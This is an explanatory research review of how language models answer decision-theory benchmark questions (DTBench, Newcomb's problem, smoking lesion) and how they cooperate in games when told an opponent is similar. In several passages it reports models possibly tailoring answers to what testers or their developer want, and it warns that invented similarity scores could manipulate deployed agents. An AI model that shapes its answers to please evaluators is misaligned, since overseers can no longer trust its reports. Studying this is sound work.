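Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of FDT's authors, thinks a skilled reader could still find signs of FDT in a model's answers to the classic problems. According to *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of the system card for an earlier Claude model, he suggests checking whether the model both takes one box in Newcomb's problem, as EDT and FDT advise, and smokes in the smoking lesion, as CDT and FDT advise.

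An evidential agent who accepts the tickle defence would pass this check too. In the comments, one of DTBench's makers explained that the benchmark has very few questions like the smoking lesion because defenders of EDT deny that the theory recommends not smoking in realistic versions. XOR blackmail is a better second test, since the tickle defence doesn't help an evidential agent there.

Another commenter offered $256 to anyone who would label the existing questions with FDT's advice. The benchmark's makers replied that it mostly needs new questions rather than new labels. They tentatively plan to add more problems where EDT and UDT disagree, which would measure how updateless a model is. They don't expect to separate FDT from updateless EDT, because it is hard to construct a case where everyone agrees that the two differ.

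The same discussion includes a breakdown of the questions on which Claude Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT over repeated runs:

| Type of question | Number |
|---|---|
| EDT, updateless EDT and FDT all give the same answer | 13 |
| Ordinary EDT differs from updateless EDT and FDT | 2 |
| EDT and FDT differ because the question mentions EDT by name | 1 |
| Unclear | 1 |
| The answer may depend on something besides decision theory | 16 |

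If Opus 4.7 consistently followed FDT, its clear disagreements with EDT would come from the second and third rows, but only three did. On 13 questions, at least some of its answers also went against FDT. One of these questions had the structure of a smoking lesion problem in which FDT and EDT (with the tickle defence) both recommend the equivalent of smoking, but Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of abstaining.

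The makers call the 16 questions in the last row "confounded". In one of them, a programmer named Alice asks her AI assistant whether it has any concerns about how a machine-learning program will behave. The assistant notices that the program would produce an agent whose behaviour is closer to CDT than to EDT. Asked whether the assistant must warn her, Opus 4.7 said no all four times, which counts as siding with CDT. But someone who rejects CDT could easily say no too, perhaps because they doubt that Alice cares.

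Other confounded questions are about arguments for one theory or the other, and someone can find an argument convincing without accepting its conclusion. Together, these 16 questions could lower a model's agreement with EDT by up to 12 percentage points, three times the gap between the perfect evidential agent and the perfect FDT agent in the example above.

### How closely ability and attitude go together

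In August 2026, DTBench's makers measured the correlation between a model's tendency to reject CDT's answers and its ability. A correlation coefficient is 1 if the results lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear trend. TextArena, in the third column, is a more general measure of ability.

| Models | DTBench capability | TextArena score | Release date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 (flagship models only) |
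| OpenAI | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| All companies | 0.80 | – | – |
| All except Anthropic | 0.78 | – | – |

For DTBench capability, a straight line accounts for 94% of the variation among Anthropic's models, 30% among OpenAI's and 64% overall, as measured by the squared correlation. Leaving out Anthropic's models hardly changes the overall figure, so the trend isn't limited to one company.

The correlations can't show why Anthropic's models follow the line so closely. Each new flagship was generally more capable than the one before, but Anthropic also trained it later, probably on different text and with different methods. Anything the company changed steadily over those years could produce the same line.

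### Possible causes

One commenter took these figures as proof that training for capability can change a model's values as a side effect, since it is unlikely that every company deliberately trained its models to favour EDT. Another replied that CDT is wrong and the models are becoming less confused.

Stronger models may agree with EDT more often because they understand more of the questions, even if their view is the same as weaker models'. Suppose every model gives the EDT answer on 80% of the questions it understands and chooses at random between two answers on the rest. A model that understands half of the questions agrees with EDT 65% of the time (half of 80% plus half of 50%), and one that understands them all agrees 80% of the time.

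The DTBench paper tested this explanation by grouping capability and attitude questions about the same scenario and checking whether a model's overall capability score still predicted its attitude after accounting for how well it understood that scenario. It did, which suggests that more capable models really do have a stronger preference. The test isn't conclusive, because a handful of questions gives only a rough measure of how well a model understands one scenario, and the overall score may partly capture understanding that those questions miss.

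Even if understanding does change a model's view, CDT could still be right. Most human decision theorists disagree with the models and favour taking both boxes. One suggested explanation is that language models know they are software and somebody could predict them perfectly. That would explain why a model takes the predictor seriously, but it isn't a reason to reject CDT, which recommends taking both boxes however accurate the predictor is.

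Anthropic's results on effort are probably the best evidence that reasoning plays some part. The same model agrees with EDT more when it reasons for longer, and differences in training can't explain this because the model's training is the same at every effort setting. But longer reasoning also gives the model more time to recall what other people have written, or to work out what the tester wants to hear. In DTBench, the results for the newest models were too noisy to show much about this effect, because extra effort no longer improves their capability scores by much.

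Training text is another likely influence. A model that names FDT or UDT as the correct theory has almost certainly learned from LessWrong or from people influenced by it. The transcript in which Mythos 5 recalled what Yudkowsky and Soares had concluded shows how directly such text can affect an answer. This influence helps explain why models favour these theories, but it less easily explains why stronger models favour them more. Stronger models might remember the text better, or companies might have trained on more of it over time, though outsiders can't check whether they did.

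Some people suspect that multi-agent training causes the correlation. One commenter considered it the most likely cause and noted that, as far as they knew, most such training isn't adversarial. Shared rewards could make a model more sympathetic to theories that recommend cooperating with copies. But Kimi's training, in which each copy had its own reward, moved it towards CDT, so the effect depends on how the company assigns rewards. The correlation also existed among models in 2024, when companies probably did much less multi-agent training.

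Developers sometimes train a model on another model's answers, which is called distillation, and this could have spread the preference between companies. One commenter wondered whether Chinese companies' models had picked up the preference for EDT from Claude this way. In the printed reasoning from the Kimi experiment, Moonshot's model at one point refers to itself as ChatGPT, which is a small sign of borrowed text. But the web is full of ChatGPT's answers, so this doesn't show that Moonshot copied anything deliberately. Copying could explain why different companies' models resemble each other, but not why the preference grew in the models they copied.

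The trend might also arise because Claude predicts what Anthropic would like it to say. Stronger models would be better at this, so their answers could change even if what they would do stayed the same. Kimi similarly considered, repeatedly, what the questioner might be testing and which answer they might expect when it reasoned about a question on LessWrong's views. It came up with several plausible accounts of what the questioner wanted, some favouring EDT and some CDT, so a model's attempts to please needn't always push it in the same direction.

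These causes can also work together. A model might learn an argument from LessWrong, need a lot of reasoning to apply it to a new problem, and be more likely to state its conclusion if the tester seems to agree.

### One box for $1,001

In early 2026, one tester informally asked seven models for their personal answer to Newcomb's problem, and all seven took one box. The models were Gemini 3, Claude Opus 4.5, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4, Qwen3-Max, ChatGPT 5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. There were few repetitions, and the models' stated confidence changed noticeably when the tester asked again.

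The tester then asked whether their answer would change if the opaque box could hold only $1,001 instead of $1,000,000. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the expected payoffs are:

One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99

Two-boxing: 0.01 × $2,001 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $1,010.01

An evidential agent should now take both boxes. So should an FDT agent, because these are also the average payoffs of the two policies. One-boxing has the higher average payoff only if the predictor is right more than about 99.95% of the time, and even with a perfect predictor it gains $1.

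Only DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes. Gemini became much less confident but kept its answer, and Qwen declined to give a personal view this time. DeepSeek had assumed a 99% accurate predictor and done the calculation above, so it switched using EDT reasoning. Grok did a similar calculation, found that two-boxing was worth about $20 more, and still took one box.

The tester thought this made Grok more principled than DeepSeek. But none of CDT, EDT or FDT recommends giving up $20 on average, so Grok's answer looks more like a habit of one-boxing than the result of any of them. DTBench would score that habit as agreement with EDT in the usual version of the problem.

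Claude also kept to one box. It reasoned that one-boxing would still earn $1,001 instead of $1,000, which is correct only if the predictor is practically perfect. It added that the size of the million-dollar prize had been part of one-boxing's appeal, and that switching at low stakes would show it had never been a principled one-boxer. An evidential agent, however, should choose based on the stakes and the predictor's accuracy.

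In the smoking lesion, the same models all chose to smoke, except Qwen, which again declined. All those that chose to smoke were very confident except Kimi, and some mentioned FDT. One-boxing and smoking together are the pattern that Yudkowsky proposed to look for, but they also fit an evidential agent who accepts the tickle defence. The answers could equally come from memory, since both problems are famous and a model can learn the popular answer to each one separately. Opus 4.7's choice in the disguised smoking lesion hints at this, because it suggests that a model family can give the popular answer to the famous case without applying the reasoning behind it elsewhere. However, Opus 4.7 is a different model, and this was a single question.

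### Whose opinion the model gives

Another tester asked models philosophical questions under different instructions. By default, Fable 5 took both boxes in Newcomb's problem. When the tester told it to ignore the consensus among philosophers and think about its own position, it took one. Similar instructions also greatly changed the answers of other models, including the most capable ones.

Philosophers lean towards two-boxing, so a model that defers to them will two-box, while one that defers to LessWrong will one-box. The test shows that deference affects Claude's answers, and that it can hide a preference for one-boxing as well as create the appearance of one. As its author acknowledged, the test doesn't show whether Claude also tries to predict what Anthropic wants.

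DTBench can't easily distinguish EDT from FDT, but asking a model directly which theory is correct avoids this problem. The Kimi researchers asked Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 100 times each, and both named FDT every time. Fable 5 often added that it prefers LessWrong-style theories more generally. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* reports that Opus 4.7 also denies endorsing EDT when asked directly, although it sides with EDT on most of the attitude questions.

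However, FDT recommends one-boxing, so Fable 5's default answer to Newcomb's problem contradicted the theory it named. It may have interpreted one question as a request for the prevailing expert view and the other as a request for its own. Someone who asked only for its favourite theory would expect it to take one box, while its answer about the boxes alone might suggest that it follows CDT.

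## How language models act when told the other player is similar

A model's stated decision theory may not predict its choices, so researchers can learn more by having models play a game and varying how much each player's choice reveals about the other's. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) did this with nine models in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, telling each one how similar the other player was on a scale from 0% to 100%. Most defected when the score was low and cooperated when it was high, as an evidential agent would. But some did the same when the score came from coin tosses.

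### A score from 0% to 100%

The main game was a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each payoff was 1 higher than in the twin prisoner's dilemma, which doesn't affect any comparison, so the figures below use the earlier payoffs. The two actions had neutral labels, and the model gave a probability for each. Kundu and colleagues told the model to maximise its own points and said that the other player had the same aim and could see the same score.

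The first wording gave only a similarity score, such as 70%, for the model and its opponent. Some models took this to mean a similar style or similar values, some the chance that the two answers would match, and others the chance that both players drew their answers from the same distribution. The final wording defined the score as a measure of how similarly the two players reason and reach conclusions when they face the same strategic problem.

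Each model answered ten times at each of 11 scores. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the much older GPT-4o defected nearly every time.

| Model | Cooperation as the score rises from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Switches sharply from never to always |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Rises from never to always over several scores |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises from never to always |
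| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% when the score is 80%, then falls back to zero |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Never cooperates |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both actions at every score and cooperates slightly more at high ones |

The six models in the first three rows all reached full cooperation at a score between 60% and 80%. With ten answers, a rate of 70% has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so the height of Haiku's peak is uncertain, but chance can't explain its fall to zero.

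### What the models wrote

Haiku's written reasoning shows how a higher similarity score could make it less cooperative. In one answer at 80%, it calculated that cooperating had the higher expected payoff if the other player was 80% likely to reach the same conclusion. In an answer at 100%, it reasoned that defecting is better whatever the other player does and that an identical reasoner would notice this too, so it defected. GPT 5.4 mini gave much the same argument at 100%. Both models used the similarity to predict the other player's choice only after they had settled on defecting. An evidential agent would also consider what the other player would probably do if the agent itself cooperated.

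Kundu and colleagues had another model check all the written reasoning for 17 kinds of consideration. Maximising one's own payoff was important for every model at every score. As the score rose, more answers used what the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality, the idea that players in the same position who reason alike will reach the same decision, so each should choose what is best if everyone chooses it. This reasoning appeared in up to 96% of answers at the highest scores. Concern for the players' combined payoff was mostly absent.

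The emphasis on self-interest isn't surprising, because the models were instructed to maximise their own points. The lack of concern for the other player is more informative. A causal agent that cares about its copy's payoff would also cooperate, but the lack of concern rules out that explanation, at least if the written reasoning reflects what drove the choice. A model cooperating out of kindness would also have had little reason to wait for a score of 60%.

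### A similarity equilibrium

Kundu and colleagues define a *similarity equilibrium* to describe these choices. A player considering a change of strategy assumes that the other player would make the same change with probability *b* and otherwise keep their current strategy. In a Nash equilibrium, the other player's strategy is held fixed.

Suppose both players use strategy *s*, and write u(s, t) for the payoff of playing *s* against *t*. The strategy *s* is stable if, for every alternative *s′*,

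u(s, s) ≥ b × u(s′, s′) + (1 − b) × u(s′, s)

When *b* is 0, the condition becomes u(s, s) ≥ u(s′, s), which defines a Nash equilibrium. When *b* is 1, it becomes u(s, s) ≥ u(s′, s′), so a strategy is stable only if the players would do no better by both using another strategy.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. A player who cooperates with probability *y*, against one who cooperates with probability *z*, therefore earns 2z − y on average. Suppose both currently cooperate with probability *x*, and one considers changing to *y*. It expects the other to cooperate with probability b × y + (1 − b) × x, so the change is worth

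2 × (b × y + (1 − b) × x) − y = 2 × (1 − b) × x + (2b − 1) × y

Only the last term depends on *y*. If *b* is above one half, that term grows with *y*, so always cooperating is best for the player and is the only stable strategy. If *b* is below one half, always defecting is the only stable strategy. At exactly one half, every strategy is stable. In one answer at a score of 50%, Kimi K2.6 identified this tie and cooperated. In another, it defected because defecting was safer if its estimate of the similarity was slightly wrong.

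Lewis's threshold for these payoffs was a 75% chance that the players make the same choice. This is consistent with a threshold of one half for *b*, because if *b* is 50% and the other player tosses a coin whenever it doesn't follow the change, the two choices match 75% of the time.

The difference matters when a model has to decide what a score of 70% means. Suppose it means that the other player shares the model's reasoning with probability 70% and otherwise defects. Then the evidential values are:

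Cooperating: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

Defecting: 0

If the score means that the two players make the same choice 70% of the time, it is below Lewis's threshold and defecting is better.

With scores in steps of ten, an evidential agent would start cooperating at 60% under the first interpretation and at 80% under the second. The six models switched within that range. Their reasoning contains both interpretations, though the first is more common.

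The concept assumes evidential reasoning, since a causal agent would defect whatever the value of *b*. Kundu and colleagues use it to describe how models behave and don't claim to settle whether the behaviour is rational. FDT could also recommend cooperating at high scores, but that would depend on how much of the similarity comes from a shared decision procedure, which a percentage doesn't show.

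### Where the theory fits the models' choices

The theory is most successful at predicting how the models respond to changed payoffs. If cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player *k*, the same calculation puts the threshold at 1/k, which is Hamilton's rule with similarity in place of relatedness. Kundu and colleagues raised the benefit from 2 to 5 and then to 10, which lowers the threshold from 50% to 20% and then to 10%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then cooperated almost every time once the score reached a level between 10% and 30%. Multiplying all the original payoffs by 3 or 10 leaves the threshold at 50%, and it made no real difference to the models' choices. If the models had merely treated a high score as a friendly signal, raising the benefit shouldn't have changed the score at which they switched.

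More reasoning also brought Gemini's behavior closer to the theory. At its highest reasoning setting, it switched abruptly from defecting to cooperating, whereas with little reasoning it made the switch gradually over several scores.

The theory predicts the models' choices less well in a public goods game with three players. Each player can keep 1 point or contribute it, and a contribution grows to 1.5 points and is divided equally, so everyone gets 0.5. A contributor therefore loses 0.5 points overall. If each of the other two would join in with probability *b*, the contributor can expect 2*b* extra contributions, worth 0.5 each, for a gain of *b*. This gain exceeds the loss when *b* is above one half, the same threshold as before. But only Gemini contributed at high rates from 60% upwards. DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time, and Haiku never contributed at all.

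Kundu and colleagues suggest that a third player may put models off because, at a score of 50%, there is only a 25% chance that both of the others join in. But a careful evidential agent would also take into account the 50% chance that exactly one joins in, which means the expected number is still one.

In some games, the theory gives no answer. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both earn that price. Otherwise, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. If both charge 2, a seller who switches to 5 expects to earn 5*b*, which is more than 2 if *b* is above 0.4. If both charge 5, a seller who undercuts to 4 expects to earn 6 − 2*b*, which is more than 5 if *b* is below 0.5. Undercutting also raises expected earnings from shared prices of 3 and 4, so no strategy is stable when *b* is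 between 0.4 and 0.5. At a score of 100%, both sellers should clearly charge 5. DeepSeek mostly undercut at that score, even though it had cooperated at slightly lower ones.

Low scores caused confusion too. In a game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. At a score of 0%, Gemma always went straight. This makes sense if 0% means that the other driver will do the opposite, but not if it means that the two choices are unrelated, as it does in the theory.

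### Scores made of coin tosses

An evidential agent should respond to the evidence a score gives about the other player, however the score is worded. Kundu and colleagues tested this by replacing "70% similar" with "30% different" or "30% dissimilar". Gemini's choices hardly changed, and DeepSeek cooperated slightly less. Haiku stopped cooperating altogether, and Gemma cooperated only when the difference was 0%.

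Kundu and colleagues then told the models where the score supposedly came from. The sources included a personality test, moral dilemmas, difficult academic questions, the Newcomb-like questions in DTBench, and a survey of career interests with items such as how much one would like to drive a bus. In two controls, an outside process tossed a coin or rolled a die for each player, regardless of what the player wrote, and the score was how often the two random sequences matched.

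The source of the similarity score made little difference. Gemini and Haiku cooperated more as the score rose, even when it came from coin flips or dice rolls. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly identified these scores as noise, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the random sequences matched perfectly.

This counts against the view that the models were weighing evidence, but it doesn't refute it. The prompt still stated that the other player's decision-making was, say, 80% similar to the model's own. A model that believed this had all the evidence it needed, and its mistake was not to ask how coin tosses could show such a thing, even though the instructions encouraged it to think hard about how important the source was. So the result shows that some models judge evidence about other players poorly, but they may still use that evidence as EDT recommends.

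Naming a source also stopped Haiku's cooperation from collapsing at high scores, and Haiku cooperated at generally high rates from 60% upwards. Its argument that identical reasoners must both defect therefore didn't reflect a firm commitment to CDT.

Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but wasn't available. This is harder to call a mistake, because an agent that considered every value of *b* equally likely would expect an average of one half, where cooperating and defecting are equally good.

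Kundu and colleagues also tested real similarity scores, measured in two ways. Five models answered 150 questions from each of four tests, and the researchers calculated how often each pair agreed. Each model also read another's answers and reasoning, without seeing its own, and judged how similar the two models were. The models then played each other after being told one of these scores. The table gives the average payoff, where 0 means that everyone defected and 1 that everyone cooperated. Each act of cooperation adds 1 to the players' joint payoff, so the average payoff also equals the share of choices that were cooperative.

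| Test behind the score | Score from measured agreement | Score judged by the models |
|---|---|---|
| Moral choices | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Personality | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Newcomb-like questions | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Difficult academic questions | 0.02 | 0.62 |

The group included GPT 5.4 mini, so the average couldn't exceed 0.8 if that model kept defecting. The models' answers to the academic questions differed so much that almost all of them defected when similarity was measured by agreement. When they judged their similarity to one another instead, they rated it as high and mostly cooperated. Kundu and colleagues warn that someone could use invented scores to manipulate deployed agents that are this easily convinced of a resemblance.

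### Shared reasoning or shared identity

Earlier experiments identified the other player to the model, rather than giving a similarity score that describes only how that player decides. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had models play a repeated public goods game, and in one condition told each model that it was playing against itself, identified by name. This changed how much the models contributed. A model might treat its namesake differently out of something like loyalty, or because it expects a copy to act as it does.

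Za, Panos and Čuhel (2026) separated these explanations in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, a study of seven frontier models and more than 200,000 decisions. Models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy of themselves, so the apparent effect of self-recognition came from the expected correlation. This supports the evidential explanation, though FDT could also recommend cooperating with a stranger who follows the same decision procedure.

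Loyalty may still matter in other settings. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) studied whether five models act as if other models' welfare matters, for example by supporting a subagent that expresses distress. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more of this regard towards their own model family than towards others. The study can't establish that concern for welfare caused the behaviour. If it did, a model could cooperate with its own family out of that concern, even if it didn't treat its choice as evidence of theirs.

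Outside an experiment, an agent may not be given a similarity score and would then have to infer the similarity itself. Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) report in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* that models can do this. Each agent saw either a record of its games with the other player or a record of how both had played against the same third parties. When the agents planned ahead carefully, they consistently converged on cooperation in social dilemmas where standard game theory predicts defection.

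Agents that see records of their past games with each other might cooperate to return a favour. This can't explain cooperation between agents that have only played third parties, so a more natural explanation is that they inferred from the records that they are similar.

Meulemans and colleagues explain the result with what they call an embedded agent, which predicts its own future actions along with those of other agents and is uncertain about its own decision-making algorithm. Standard game theory instead treats an agent's decision as separate from the world it makes predictions about. If an embedded agent finds itself leaning towards cooperation, it learns something about its algorithm, and therefore about a partner that seems to share it. The explanation requires this uncertainty, because an evidential agent that knows its own rate of cooperation defects even against a copy.

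Their "embedded equilibrium" serves a similar purpose to Kundu and colleagues' similarity equilibrium but has no fixed number *b*. Instead, the agent's beliefs determine how much its choice reveals about the other player's, and those beliefs can be wrong. An earlier theoretical paper, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), proved that embedded agents approach a "subjective" version of this equilibrium, in which each agent acts well given its beliefs. Two agents that wrongly believed they were alike could therefore cooperate for a while, much as the models did after reading each other's answers to the academic questions.

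### Whether stated attitudes predict play

Kundu and colleagues gave the same five models questions from DTBench, so they had most of what they needed to compare the models' attitudes with their choices. But they used the answers to measure how often two models agreed, and did not test whether models that side with EDT cooperate more.

Comparing results across studies also doesn't settle whether models' attitudes to decision theories match how they play. Kimi K2.6's attitudes and play do match. Before its training against copies, it often favoured theories that recommend cooperating with a copy, and it does cooperate when the similarity score is high enough. The results for OpenAI's models seem to suggest a mismatch, but they come from two different models. GPT-5.6 Sol always named FDT as the correct theory, and GPT 5.4 mini defected even at a score of 100%. GPT 5.4 mini might well name CDT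 if asked.

A proper test would ask the same models both kinds of question in separate conversations. To measure attitudes, researchers could use DTBench without its prisoner's dilemmas, which come too close to asking about the game itself. To measure play, they could use disguised dilemmas like Kimi's, add similarity scores, and set the benefit of cooperating at 2, 5 and 10. An evidential agent that treats the score as *b* would switch to cooperating near 50%, 20% and 10%, and a causal agent would never switch. Researchers could also include scores based on coin tosses to identify models that respond to any high number.

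Nine models would be too few to reliably detect a correlation between attitude and play, since it would have to be about 0.67 or more to reach the usual standard of statistical significance. More capable models also tend to side with EDT and are probably better at calculating expected payoffs, so ability alone could produce a correlation.

An experiment on a single model would avoid that problem. Researchers could train one copy on documents that argue for CDT and another on documents that argue for EDT, check that their stated attitudes now differed, and then have each play the games. If their choices also differed, the attitudes would probably be part of the cause. Kimi's training can't be used to test this, because it rewarded defection directly and the attitude changed along with the behavior.

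Attitude scores would also have to be compared with a simpler predictor of a model's behaviour, its choices in other games. Za and colleagues used each model's choices in just five to ten games to predict its behaviour in others, and these predictions accounted for about half of the variation on average. They also found that the same instruction to be "rational" pushed different models in opposite directions, so a developer would need to know how a model interprets "rational" before relying on the instruction.
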